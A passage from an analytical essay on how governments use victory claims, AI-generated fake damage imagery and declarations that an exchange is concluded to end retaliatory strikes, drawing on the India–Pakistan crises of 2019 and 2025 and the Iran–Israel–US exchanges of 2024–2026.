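The denial may have helped abroad. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, notes that Pakistani accounts present the absence of attacks on 8 May as a sign of restraint. But a government that denies a strike to look restrained abroad cannot also use that strike to satisfy people at home.

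### How hard is the damage to check?

How hard it is to verify damage depends on the weapon and on what the government claims. Experts checked Balakot fairly quickly. Clary points out that a large warhead leaves marks visible in satellite images, while the biggest Pakistani drone identified from debris in 2025 probably carried a warhead no more than a tenth the size of the one on India's BrahMos missile. Analysts can therefore test claims about ballistic missiles much better than claims about drones. Deaths are even harder to verify, since analysts cannot use satellite images to distinguish militants from civilians or count bodies under a roof.

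A government can also hide its own losses for a while. During the air battle of February 2019, Indian air defences shot down an Indian helicopter, killing six military personnel. The air force chief publicly called the shootdown a big mistake that October, more than four months after voting ended in India's general election.

But independent evidence about Balakot was available before Indians began voting on 11 April, as Reuters had published the satellite images by 6 March. The claim seems to have survived because many Indians never saw the images, distrusted them or did not care, though the available evidence doesn't show which. To help end a crisis, a victory claim may only need to go unchecked until the fighting stops. In 2025, either Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, or its foreign minister apparently agreed to pursue a ceasefire within hours of Pakistan's last attacks, before anyone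 could have assessed most of the damage.

### Is it better to tell a story or to refute one?

In 2019, Pakistan's refutation of the Indian claim was also its own victory story, because saying that the bombs had hit trees made its air force look effective. Modi could easily ignore this, since few Indians would take the Pakistani army's word over their own government's. Pakistan could have done more to prove its case, but it made independent inspection of the site difficult, according to Defense One. This suggests that it cared about something other than proving India wrong.

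A correction is more awkward when it comes from a country that people trust. The Indian air force could not dismiss the American count as enemy propaganda, so it published its evidence in the middle of an election. It had no need to send aircraft, and by then the crisis had been over for more than a month. If the American officials had spoken on 28 February, while Pakistan still held the pilot, Modi would have found it harder to call the air battle a success and stop retaliating.

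In 2025, India put much more effort into proof. It showed video and satellite images of the first strikes at a press conference, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) interprets as a lesson from Balakot. After the strikes of 10 May, it released satellite images of nine of the 11 sites. The doubts about Balakot may have made a merely symbolic strike less useful to India, because a government that wants to convince foreign analysts has a reason to do damage visible in satellite images. This is an inference from India's behaviour, and other motives, such as deterring further attacks, would also explain the heavier strikes.

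### When a victory story calls for another strike

By 7 May, India had announced a limited aim and said it had achieved it, so it could stop without losing face. Pakistan could also have claimed success and stopped. Clary observes that the fighting could have ended that day, after India had struck across Pakistan and Pakistan had shown that India would lose aircraft in such raids. But Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that shooting down the jets was not enough to restore deterrence.

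Pakistan also publicised the deaths of women and children, because it wanted foreign sympathy and believed that it was the victim. But each death it announced raised *a′*, the harm that Pakistanis wanted to balance. In 2019, Pakistan officially said that India had killed nobody, which fitted a limited reply. In 2025, it claimed both that it had won an air battle and that India had killed 15 children, and the second claim was a reason to keep fighting.

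Pakistan had its best evidence of success on the first day of the 2025 fighting, yet the strikes widened for three more days. How truthful each side's claims were therefore does not explain the difference between the 2019 and 2025 crises.

### What stopped the fighting

In 2019, Pakistan's return of the captured Indian pilot gave both governments a visible reason to stop. Fear of escalation probably helped too. Carnegie Endowment (2019) discusses reported threats to use missiles during the crisis and quotes a Pakistani analyst who thought that exchanging missiles had "remarkable escalation potential". Luck also mattered, because if the pilot had died in captivity, Modi could not easily have offset the loss by claiming that India had shot down an F-16.

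The 2025 ceasefire is documented in more detail. On the evening of 9 May, Vice President JD Vance phoned Modi to warn of a high chance of dramatic escalation. At about the same time, Pakistan's military spokesman was rejecting calls for de-escalation, saying that India "should take a hit". Neither government stopped, and India struck the air bases a few hours later. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then spoke to Munir and seems to have secured Pakistan's agreement, either from Munir in that call or from Dar soon afterwards.

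At 9.15 a.m. Indian time on 10 May, Pakistan's director general of military operations called his Indian counterpart on the hotline between the two armies, but the Indian officer did not answer. They first spoke at 1.15 p.m., and at 3.30 p.m. they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Trump announced the ceasefire at 5.25 p.m. and credited American mediation. India announced it about half an hour later without mentioning the United States.

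Pakistan publicly thanked Washington, while India insisted that the two armies had settled the matter between themselves at Pakistan's request. Both accounts are partly right, because American officials carried the offer and officers from the two armies agreed the terms. India has maintained since 1972 that it and Pakistan should resolve their disputes bilaterally, so admitting to mediation would have looked like a concession. For Pakistan, foreign involvement was a gain in itself. Rubio had offered to help start talks and announced that the two governments would discuss "a broad set of issues at a neutral site". India quickly denied agreeing to this. Clary cannot tell whether the two sides had arranged the denial beforehand, as diplomats have done in other crises.

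Clary attributes Pakistan's decision to military pressure, foreign persuasion, and perhaps a sense that it had struck back and proved its point. India could have continued but apparently judged that further strikes weren't worth the danger. Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives the governments more credit, arguing that Indian and Pakistani leaders have contained escalation rather adeptly in crises since 1999, although they are no less willing to take risks. Vance's first call did not prevent the strikes on the air bases, which suggests that American pressure alone was not enough.

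Scholars disagree about how much the victory claims contributed to de-escalation. South Asian Voices holds that they made it politically possible. McClafferty interviewed 30 experts and former diplomats and officers from the two countries. Many said that stories of success had let each side stop without seeming to back down, but she reports no evidence that these stories were decisive.

The events of 7 May support her caution, since both governments could have claimed success that day and the fighting went on. But such claims could still have been necessary to end the fighting, even if they weren't enough on their own. If Pakistan had launched nothing against Indian bases by the morning of 10 May, Munir might have found Rubio's proposal much harder to accept. He accepted it knowing little about what his missiles had hit, so firing them may have mattered more to him than the result. Testing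 this would require evidence of what Pakistan's leaders said to one another that morning, and none is public.

### Living with the ending

Victory claims are easier to link to events after the fighting. Good Authority reports that surveys showed a modest rise in support for Modi and his party after Balakot. The Caravan's *The Balakot Misdirection* calls the episode a military failure that still gave him the boost he needed for a comfortable second term. Neither source can show how many votes came from the claims and how many from his decision to strike. Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, won praise abroad for returning the pilot, although international law required him to. Both air forces treated the exchange as a success. The Stimson Center's *Three Years After Balakot* quotes India's air chief saying in 2020 that Balakot had shown there was room to use air power with "escalation control".

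After May 2025, India's government told voters that force had made Pakistan stop, while Pakistan's government told its people that it had drawn a new line India would not dare to cross. Ten days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's government promoted Munir to field marshal. Such political gains give leaders a reason to leave a ceasefire alone, since new fighting could expose the weak parts of their victory claims. These gains also create what McClafferty calls a commitment trap, because people who believe their country won will expect it to do at least as well next time. Indian strikes had already grown from raids in 2016 to missile attacks in 2025.

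The two governments have not been able to keep their accounts entirely separate, because Trump, the mediator, also addresses his own audience. In his 2026 State of the Union address, he again took credit for ending the conflict and said that without American efforts it "would have been a nuclear war". According to *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026), his claims rankled New Delhi. Modi's government has to be more careful about contradicting an American president than about dismissing a Pakistani general's version as propaganda.

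## AI-generated images in wartime damage claims

During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, people in both countries could find plenty of supposed proof online of their side's success, but much of it was false. Some pictures came from old wars or video games, and others were AI-generated. Such pictures may make people at home believe a strike achieved more, without their government having to claim anything.

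### Five kinds of false evidence

Officials can exaggerate damage without using images, as Iran did when it claimed six hits on Al Udeid, where there was one. Recycled footage shows a real event but is presented with the wrong place or date. One account on X passed off a plane crash in Philadelphia as an Indian attack on the port of Karachi, according to *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) by ISD, a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation. ISD also found a clip from the combat game Arma III in a montage that an official Pakistani government account posted on 8 May.

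*Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) gives the example of a wholly generated image that showed Rawalpindi's stadium in ruins after an Indian strike. The image had no original, unlike the altered video of Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the spokesman of Pakistan's armed forces, which kept genuine footage and changed his words.

| Kind | What is genuine | Case | Views of the most-seen post |
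|---|---|---|---|
| Official exaggeration | The attack | Six hits on Al Udeid | No figure |
| Recycled footage | The event, but not the place or date | Philadelphia crash as Karachi port | 2.9 million |
| Video-game clip | Nothing | Arma III in a government montage | 2.4 million |
| Altered video | The speaker and the room | Chaudhry admits losing two jets | 824,800 |
| Generated image | Nothing | Rawalpindi stadium in ruins | 9.6 million |

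Fact-checkers can expose recycled footage by finding the original. Generated images have no original, so fact-checkers have to look for errors in the picture or get a real photograph of the place.

Khan, Raj and Khan of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a think tank in Washington, collected 1,200 posts by searching for hashtags and keywords associated with falsehoods that fact-checkers had already identified. Recycled pictures were the most common technique on both sides. Of the 437 posts they examined on X, 179 came from verified accounts, and only 73 carried a Community Note, a correction written by other users. Because the researchers searched for known falsehoods, their sample cannot show how much of what people saw was false.

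A later study by the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan recorded about 1,100 posts containing falsehoods, hate speech or AI-generated material (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026, in *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*). The Washington think tank behind the first study supplied the Indian data for this one, so it is not an independent check.

### The spokesman's false confession

The altered video of Chaudhry appeared on 8 May, the day after India's first strikes. In it he tells reporters that Pakistan has lost two JF-17 fighters, calls the loss "an emotional blow" and urges dialogue. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, describes how it traced the video in *News outlets first publish, then delete reports based on fake video*. The lips did not match the words, so the checkers searched for matching frames and found a press conference from 27 December 2024. In both videos, the same journalists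 sat in the same order and wore the same clothes. A detection program scored the audio 99 per cent for AI generation and the images 3 per cent.

Several Indian news outlets treated the confession as real. News18 Bangla broadcast part of it, and the Times of India reported that Pakistan had admitted the losses. The Statesman and the Free Press Journal ran similar stories. Alt News found that News18 Bangla, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal later removed their reports, and that the Times of India rewrote its headline and story at the same web address.

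The Express Tribune's *FACT CHECK* called the video a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person, on the day it appeared. The Pakistani paper thought the footage came from a press conference Chaudhry gave that day, but the matching journalists make the December date much more convincing. The next afternoon, the Indian site BOOM published a forensic opinion from Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, who found that the voice was AI-generated and the mouth movements were out of sync with it (Chatterjee, in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*).

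The corrections did not reach everyone who saw the video. ISD found that its two most popular posts had about 1.2 million combined views by 14 May, and neither carried a Community Note. A fake video of Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" got a note within a day. ISD suggests that users may have found it harder to tell whether the Chaudhry video was real because he is less well known.

A faked confession can be persuasive because people give extra weight to what an enemy admits against his own interest. Indians had reason to doubt their own air force's claims, but the matter seemed settled if Pakistan's spokesman appeared to confirm them. Pakistani users later used the same tactic. Dawn reports that they circulated a deepfake of India's army chief admitting the loss of 250 soldiers and six jets, the number of jets Pakistan had claimed.

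### Downed F-35s and ruined cities

BBC Verify reviewed dozens of posts from the first week of the Israel–Iran war of June 2025 for its article *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation*. The three most popular fake videos had over 100 million views between them. An AI-generated image of dozens of missiles falling on Tel Aviv had 27 million.

Many fakes were presented as evidence that Iran had shot down F-35s, the advanced American-made fighters that Israel flies. In one image, a crowd surrounds a fallen jet in the desert, but the people are as large as the vehicles and the sand shows no sign of a crash. A TikTok clip with 21.1 million views came from a flight simulator, and TikTok removed it after the BBC asked about it. Lisa Kaplan of the analysis company Alethea estimated that Iran would have destroyed 15 per cent of Israel's F-35s if all the clips had been real. The BBC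 had not been able to authenticate any footage of a lost F-35. CBS News' *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say* describes other clips that showed Tel Aviv high-rises reduced to rubble.

Iranian state media shared fake footage of strikes and a generated picture of a downed F-35. The Israeli military posted old footage of missile barrages as new. Much of the other misleading material came from accounts whose owners the BBC could not identify. One of them, Daily Iran Military, had no obvious tie to the Iranian government and doubled its following to 1.4 million in six days. Kaplan said that a network previously linked to Russian influence operations was driving some of the interest in F-35s. Russia may want buyers to doubt American weapons, so a picture that looks like an Iranian boast may serve Russia's interests.

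These view counts are weak evidence of what Iranians believed, because one person can account for several views and the viewers could be anywhere. Vera Files' *Fact check* found an AI-generated video of air strikes on Iran with 17.6 million views across three Facebook accounts popular with Filipinos. Inside Iran, the internet shutdown kept many people from seeing such posts, so state media probably mattered more to the domestic audience than viral posts on X.

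### The 2026 Iran war

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, BBC Verify found AI-generated videos and fabricated satellite images that together had hundreds of millions of views (Copeland, *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech*). One video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv appeared in more than 300 posts (TechBriefly, *BBC Verify U.S.-Iran conflict sees record-breaking deepfake content*, 2026). The British charity Full Fact identified at least 20 widely shared false or misleading items, and much of the misinformation was still old footage with a new caption (Jewish News, *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict*).

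Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* reports that a single coordinated campaign drew 145 million views in under two weeks, and classifies 19 per cent of the accounts it analysed as inauthentic. Cyabra sells services for detecting such campaigns, so it has a commercial interest in finding large ones.

The view totals for 2026 look larger than those for 2025, but the BBC's 2025 figure covers three videos and its 2026 figure covers many more items. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* asks whether the Iran war marked a real leap from the early Israel–Hamas war, when AI content was only a small fraction of the misleading material. Answering that requires measuring AI's share of all false material in each war, which view totals do not measure.

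The fabricated satellite images may matter more than the totals. Satellite pictures cast doubt on India's claims about Balakot and exposed the damage at Al Udeid. If people learn that anyone can fake such pictures, they may stop trusting the best evidence they have about a distant strike.

### Who makes the fakes

It is harder to show that a state made a fake than that it spread one. The Pakistani government's account posted the montage with the game clip, but ISD does not say who edited it. Kiren Rijiju, an Indian cabinet minister, shared a post that used a picture of a 2023 naval drill as evidence of an attack on Karachi. Iranian state media spread the picture of the F-35, but the BBC did not establish who had generated it. Fact-checkers did not identify who made the Chaudhry video either. Khan and colleagues at the Digital Rights Foundation warn that public data often cannot prove a state's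 involvement, and they treat their findings on coordination as indicative rather than conclusive.

Other people make fakes for money. Some platforms pay popular accounts according to their audience, and Copeland reports that creators were earning from false videos of the 2026 war. Particle News' *AI war fakes flood social platforms during Iran conflict* reports that X responded by saying paid creators would lose their share of revenue for 90 days if they posted AI war videos without disclosing that they were AI-generated. Volunteers also spread false claims. In May 2025, the Indian account Jaipur Dialogues told its followers to amplify any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false".

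A government that wants to end an exchange of strikes can soften its own claims, but it has much less control over what creators and volunteers post. Khan and colleagues at the Digital Rights Foundation found that harmful posts on YouTube rose significantly after the 2025 ceasefire. The government that struck first could easily mistake such posts for official boasting and conclude that the other government wants to keep fighting.

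### Cheap satisfaction

The hopeful argument is that fake images partly substitute for a real strike. In the model of the acceptable range, they raise *x*, the harm that people at home wrongly believe their side has done. The first striker can ignore a boast from an anonymous account more easily than one from a president, so *k* should stay low. The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict* quotes the view that such images manufactured "a sense of India's triumph".

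*Seeing is disbelieving*, which combines survey data from Iraq with records of the coalition's air campaign against Islamic State, offers some indirect support for this. It finds that people close to the fighting are better at recognizing wartime falsehoods. The domestic audience for a strike abroad is usually far from the target. People in Mumbai could not check the stadium in Rawalpindi by walking past it, as residents there could. A fake image might therefore satisfy the Indian public without convincing the Pakistani one.

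A public that believes it is winning may not want the fighting to stop. Indian channels falsely reported that the army had seized Islamabad. An essay in Scroll.in links such fabricated claims to the backlash against India's foreign secretary when he announced the ceasefire, and against the chief of defence staff after he seemed to admit aircraft losses. The backlash came from the angriest part of the public and may not reflect majority opinion, but it suggests that fakes can make a public harder to satisfy rather than easier. In the model, a fake helps the leader at home only if it raises *x* by more than it raises *D*.

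### Anger, error and disbelief

Fakes may also make an exchange harder to end by enraging the public on the other side. Pakistani accounts spread generated pictures of an Indian pilot, Shivangi Singh, as a prisoner, and Khan and colleagues at the Digital Rights Foundation describe many sexualised images of Indian servicewomen. If Cho is right that insults provoke even when nobody dies, these images could have raised the demand for retaliation in India. During the 2026 war, Atkinson (2026), in *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation*, debunked a fake picture of wrapped bodies after a strike on an Iranian school. That picture could have had a similar effect in Iran. According to the study from Washington, online falsehoods fed the real escalation of May 2025, but its evidence consists of posts and their reach. Khan and colleagues state that they did not try to measure direct effects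 on public opinion.

Officials can also spread false claims. At least ten Indian news channels repeated the story about Karachi's port, and on 9 May the port's own account announced "heavy damage" in a post that the port blamed on hackers. Pakistani commanders could have checked that claim with a phone call, but a false report about India's preparations would have been much harder to check. No public evidence shows that a fake changed a military order in either war. The politicians who shared fakes may have believed them or found them useful.

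The last danger is that people dismiss genuine evidence. When CNN asked Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, for proof that his forces had shot down Indian jets, he answered, "It's all over social media", according to The Juggernaut's *This Conflict's Disinformation is Out of Control*. India had lost aircraft, but ISD found popular posts that illustrated the claim with photographs of older crashes. Anyone who wanted to deny the real losses could point to those posts.

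People have also rejected authentic footage. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) recounts how supporters of the army in Sudan's civil war claimed that the rival commander known as Hmedti was dead and that every video of him alive was fake. Notable politicians endorsed the claim, and many people believed it even though deepfake detection contradicted it. Five days into the 2026 Iran war, social media users were already labelling real images as false, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*. Automated checking can make the confusion worse. In June 2025, X's chatbot, Grok, repeatedly told users that a generated video of Iranian missile trucks was real.

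The Cipher Brief's *When deepfakes become doctrine* argues that Iran spreads obvious fakes partly so that it can dismiss true evidence later. It cites research in the American Political Science Review that found politicians gain support by falsely calling a damaging story misinformation. That research mostly concerned written reports of scandals, and the article acknowledges that extending it to video is speculation. Iran's intent is also hard to show, since creators working for money would produce the same confusion.

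Experiments have tested parts of these arguments. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, examined how calling an authentic political speech false affects its credibility and people's policy preferences. Justwan, Baumgaertner and Berejikian (2026), in *The causes and consequences of public misperceptions*, studied a question closer to retaliation. They randomly exposed Americans to false Russian justifications for invading Ukraine, and to corrections, and measured support for various American responses. But those claims were about why the war began, and the United States had not been attacked. No published study appears to measure whether fake pictures of damage increase or reduce public support for retaliation.

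A restrained strike like the president's could fail if people don't believe how little damage it did. Suppose the neighbour wants to let the matter drop and releases film of the radar post showing a few craters and no bodies. If his public has spent a week looking at fakes, his rivals can say that he generated the film to hide dead soldiers. He might do better to take foreign reporters to the ridge.

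## Declaring the exchange concluded

The neighbour's public may accept that the missiles killed nobody, but his generals may still expect more missiles the next night. The president can address that fear by announcing that she has finished. She might say that her country has answered the raid on the fuel plant, that it acted in lawful self-defence, and that it will fire again only if the neighbour does. Iranian officials made similar announcements in 2024, 2025 and 2026, though they did not always include all three points.

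### What Iranian officials announced

On 13 April 2024, the day Iran launched drones and missiles at Israel, Iran's UN mission posted on X that the matter could be "deemed concluded" and warned of a more severe response if Israel made another mistake. In a longer explanation, the mission cited Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence, and called the attack "necessary and proportionate".

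On 2 October 2024, hours after Iran's next missile attack, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi similarly wrote that Iran's action was over unless Israel "decides to invite further retaliation", according to Daily Dispatch's *Iran says action against Israel concluded unless it invites further retaliation* (2024). China Daily's *Iran's FM says military action against Israel concluded* (2024) reports that he also cited Article 51. In remarks carried by Prothom Alo's *Action against Israel concluded unless it invites further retaliation* (2024), he said Iran had privately told the Americans through Switzerland that it did not intend to continue. This private message made the public statement harder to dismiss as a show for Iranians.

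After Iran's strike on Al Udeid in June 2025, different officials offered to stop and gave the legal justification. Araghchi wrote early on 24 June that Iran did not intend to continue if Israel stopped attacking by 4 a.m. Tehran time. Iran's UN ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, gave the legal justification in a letter to the Security Council.

| Date and speaker | Claim to have finished | Legal ground | Condition for resuming | What the other side did next |
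|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2024, UN mission | Matter "deemed concluded" | Article 51 | Another Israeli mistake | Israel struck Iran within a week |
| 2 October 2024, foreign minister | Action "concluded" | Article 51 | Israel "decides to invite further retaliation" | Israel struck Iran on 26 October |
| 24–25 June 2025, foreign minister and UN ambassador | No intention to continue | Article 51, in the ambassador's letter | Israeli attacks after 4 a.m. | The United States did not reply, and a ceasefire began |
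| 8 June 2026, military command | "Painful response" delivered | None in the reported text | More attacks, including in southern Lebanon | Israel stopped striking Iran but continued in Lebanon |

The speakers had different authority. A foreign minister or a diplomat in New York can describe what the government intends, but does not command its missiles. The 2026 announcement was better evidence of what Iranian forces would do next because it came from the Khatam al-Anbiya Central Headquarters, which Xinhua's *Iran announces halt to operations against Israel* (2026) calls Iran's main military command. This difference in authority mattered again that September, when President Pezeshkian offered to return to a ceasefire agreement with Washington. Boston 25 News' *Iran's president says Iran would return to ceasefire agreement if US does* points out that the Revolutionary Guards, the most powerful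 force in the country, wanted greater concessions.

### The exchange of June 2026

A ceasefire on 8 April had stopped most of the fighting in the war that began in February. On 7 June, Israel bombed the Hezbollah-associated southern suburbs of Beirut. Space War's *Iran launches missiles at Israel for first time since Mideast truce* reports that Iran, Hezbollah's ally, then fired missiles at northern Israel, and that the Revolutionary Guards called the attack a "warning". Trump told an Axios reporter that he would ask Netanyahu not to retaliate. "Israel had its strike and Iran had its strike," he said. "We don't need another one."

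Israel struck Iran early on Monday, hitting air defences and a petrochemical company in the south-west. Iran fired again, at two air bases and some industrial sites. Its military command then announced that it was halting operations after a "painful response". According to ETV Bharat's *Iran Military Announces Halt To Operation Against Israel* (2026), the command threatened "much more severe and crushing measures" if Israeli attacks continued, "including in southern Lebanon".

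Iran's first salvo is not a clear case of face-saving retaliation. NIAC's *A New Iranian Doctrine*, an analysis by an Iranian-American advocacy group, stresses that nobody had attacked Iran itself and interprets the missiles as an attempt to enforce a red line over Lebanon, which is closer to deterrence. Iran fired the second salvo in reply to strikes on its own soil.

The two governments explained the halt differently. Iran's command presented it as following a successful response and, as bne IntelliNews' *Iran halts strikes on Israel after 'painful response' over Lebanon, commander says* (2026) notes, did not mention Trump's request for both sides to stop. A senior Israeli official said that Israel was stopping "at Trump's request" (Arnaout, *Israel to halt attacks on Iran at Trump's request*, 2026). Netanyahu instead credited Israeli force, saying that Iran stopped attacking after Israel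 struck it (The Tribune, *Netanyahu declares pause in strikes*). As in the India–Pakistan crises, neither government had to accept the other's story to stop.

### Why words that cost nothing might matter

A state that plans another salvo can also say it has finished, perhaps to catch its enemy off guard. Game theorists call statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker "cheap talk". Such statements can still be informative if the speaker and the listener share some goals.

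Suppose the neighbour thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the president plans another salvo. If he waits and it comes, he will lose 10 points on an invented scale. He can prevent it by bombing her launchers first, but that would prolong the fighting and lose him 3 points. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, so he bombs the launchers. He would wait if he put the chance of another salvo below 30 per cent.

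Now suppose that a president who wants to stop always announces it, while one who plans another salvo makes the same announcement with probability *d*. By Bayes' rule, the chance of another salvo after the announcement is

0.4*d* / (0.4*d* + 0.6).

Let *d* be the probability that a president who plans another salvo would falsely declare the exchange concluded. If she would always lie, *d* is 1 and the neighbour learns nothing from the announcement. If she would lie only a quarter of the time, the announcement lowers his estimate of the chance of another salvo to about 14 per cent, and he waits. The announcement changes his decision as long as *d* is below about 0.64.

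A leader who plans to fire again has some reasons not to claim that the exchange is over. The deception may work only once, and it could embarrass a mediator whose help she will need later. Firing again would also be awkward at home and could lose her some support, because it suggests that her first reply did not settle the matter. The announcement may therefore harm her slightly, but only if she breaks her word.

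### A place to stop

Even if both leaders want to stop, they need to stop at the same point. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and most chose noon. Neither choice had any special merit except that each person could expect the other to think of it. Such a choice is now called a focal point, or Schelling point.

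One strike each is an obvious stopping point because nobody has to compare the damage. A public declaration can mark another stopping point, since both governments have heard it and each knows that the other has. Without a declaration, the government that struck first may mistake the end of the other's attack for a pause between salvos.

On 7 June, Trump proposed one strike each for Israel and Iran, but he and Israel disagreed about where to start counting. He counted the bombing of Beirut as Israel's strike. Israel treated Lebanon as a separate front, so by its count Iran had struck and Israel had not yet replied.

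Iran's declaration was only one reason the fighting stopped on Monday. Trump had publicly called for a ceasefire before Iran's announcement, according to The Media Line's *Israel Announces It Is Stopping Strikes on Iran*. According to Israeli media reports cited by NIAC, Trump warned Netanyahu that Israel could end up "fighting alone" if it widened the conflict. Iran's declaration may have made it easier for Netanyahu to agree, since he could tell Israelis that Iran had stopped first.

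### Allies, conditions and the last blow

A leader can speak only for the forces she controls. On 8 June, the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, also fired a missile at Israel and threatened shipping in the Red Sea, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran's military says it is halting offensive operations against Israel* (2026). One side's decision to stop also does not bind the other. In late July, Trump paused American strikes on Iran on a Friday, and the following Tuesday Iran fired ballistic missiles at an American base in Jordan (Israel National News' *First time in days*). The United States struck Iran again the next day.

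The condition can also cancel most of what the declaration promises. Araghchi's wording in October 2024 let Iran decide what counted as an invitation to retaliate. In June 2026, Iran's command named southern Lebanon in its condition, and Israel said the same day that it would continue there "at full force". Iran could therefore have resumed firing almost immediately without breaking its word.

Israel's official also set a condition, saying that Israel would bomb Beirut's southern suburbs again if Hezbollah fired at Israeli communities. Such a bombing would give Iran its stated reason to fire at Israel. Hezbollah, which had taken no part in either declaration, could therefore restart the exchange by firing at those communities.

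Each side may also want to strike last. On 26 October 2024, Israel replied to the attack that Araghchi had declared over. Its military spokesman, Daniel Hagari, then announced that "we have concluded the Israeli response", in a statement collected by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). If both governments insist on striking last, neither can end the exchange by declaring it concluded. It ends only if one of them leaves a strike unanswered, as Iran did after Hagari's announcement.

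Just Security's *Reprisals and the Paradox of Trust* (April 2026) offers a more basic reason for doubt. It uses "reprisal" broadly, for force meant to make an enemy change its behaviour. A reprisal works only if the enemy believes that it did something, that the force is a response, and that the force will stop if the behaviour stops. If the aim is to influence the enemy's public, the public has to believe this too.

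The article argues that Iran and Israel cannot meet these conditions. Iran sees its closure of the Strait of Hormuz as a response to earlier attacks, and probably expects more attacks whatever it does. Israel likewise does not believe its own restraint would stop Iran. Enemies who trusted each other enough for reprisals to work would probably not be fighting this kind of war.

The argument is weaker for a simple closing declaration. The president asks the neighbour to believe only that no more missiles are coming, which he can check each night. She would need much more trust if she also demanded that he change his behaviour elsewhere. Iran made such a demand over Lebanon, and Netanyahu rejected it as a "new equation" that he would not allow.

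### Why governments call it self-defence

Iranian officials described one attack in two ways on 31 August 2026, after American forces struck Larak, an island in the Strait of Hormuz. The Revolutionary Guards said they had hit bases in Jordan "in response to" American aggression, while the foreign ministry called the same strikes "legitimate defense", according to Daily Sabah's *Iran, US trade strikes for 1st time in month*. The ministry's wording has a legal purpose. The Carnegie Endowment explains that the UN Charter allows force only with the Security Council's authorisation or as a necessary and proportionate act of self-defence against an armed attack.

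In the narrow legal sense, a reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make another state obey the law. Lawyers generally agree that the UN Charter outlaws armed reprisals because it prohibits punitive and other non-defensive force. According to Just Security, no party to the 2026 war had claimed to be carrying out reprisals in this sense.

In practice, whether force counts as self-defence or punishment depends largely on whether it is meant to stop an attack or prevent another, or to answer one that is already over. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that Israel and the United States attacked Iran unlawfully, giving Iran a basis for using force. But it calls Iran's counterattacks "mere punitive reprisals" because Iran could not reasonably expect them to make it safer. Iran could object that showing it will hit back deters further attacks, but if that were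 enough, almost any reprisal would count as self-defence.

This creates a problem for face-saving retaliation. The president can easily argue that a strike on an empty ridge was proportionate, but not that it was necessary, since it did nothing to stop the neighbour's aircraft. Declaring that she has answered the raid makes the strike sound even more like punishment. In April 2024, Iran's diplomats partly avoided this problem by saying that Iran was responding to "recurring military aggressions", which made the danger appear to be continuing. Their main example was the bombing of Iran's diplomatic premises in Damascus.

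L'Orient Today's *Iran tells UN strikes on Israel are self-defense* (2025) notes that Article 51 also requires a state to tell the Security Council immediately what it has done in self-defence. Governments usually do this by letter, which the UN circulates to members. The letter is not a request for permission, and the Council seldom rules on whether the claim is valid. But failing to send one can count against a state. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice treated the lack of a report as a possible sign that a state did not believe its own claim.

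Iran's letter about the April 2024 attack was dated the same day, as Iran's UN mission (2024) recalled in a later letter. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2025) reported the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites five days after they took place. Iran replied that the American claim of self-defence was legally unfounded. Such letters put each government's position on record, where friendly governments can pick it up and repeat it. According to the United Nations, Russia's representative said at a Council meeting in 2026 that Iran had the same right to self-defence as any other member.

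A letter can also reassure a third country. In his letter on the Al Udeid strike, Iravani repeated before the Council the assurance Iran had already given Qatar (Iran International's *Iran tells UN its strike on US base in Qatar was defensive* (2025)). The letter became public after the ceasefire had begun, so its publication cannot explain why Trump did not retaliate for the strike.

Iran's command had a harder legal case to make in June 2026 because it said it had acted in support of the Lebanese people. The law allows a state to help another defend itself, but the same 1986 judgment held that the state under attack must ask for that help.

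A government can also use its letter to claim that an earlier exchange never ended. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Washington described its new war on Iran as "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" that it had reported in June 2025. On that view, the ceasefire after Al Udeid had only paused the conflict.

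## How the first striker can let the reply end the exchange

A leader can declare an exchange over, but the state she has just hit decides whether to fire again. If the neighbour bombs the power stations the morning after the president's strike on the ridge, her warning, choice of target and speech will not have ended the exchange. For it to end, the neighbour's leader has to leave her strike unanswered or answer it so lightly that she can let his reply pass. Several moves can make that easier.

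- He can move people and equipment out of the way, so that he has no deaths to explain.
- He can understate the damage to his own public.
- He can leave the president's boasts uncorrected.
- He can praise her restraint, as Trump did when he thanked Iran for its notice before the strike on Al Udeid.
- He can answer in a form that both governments are able to deny.

Understating the damage has a drawback, because the president's public may hear him too. Suppose her strike does harm *r* and he hides *u* of it. His own people count *r* − *u*, which must not exceed *T*, the most harm he can leave unanswered. If her people believe a share *j* of his understatement, they count *r* − *ju*, which must be at least *D*, the least they will accept. Leaving aside any exaggeration on her side, a reply works if

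*D* + *ju* ≤ *r* ≤ *T* + *u*.

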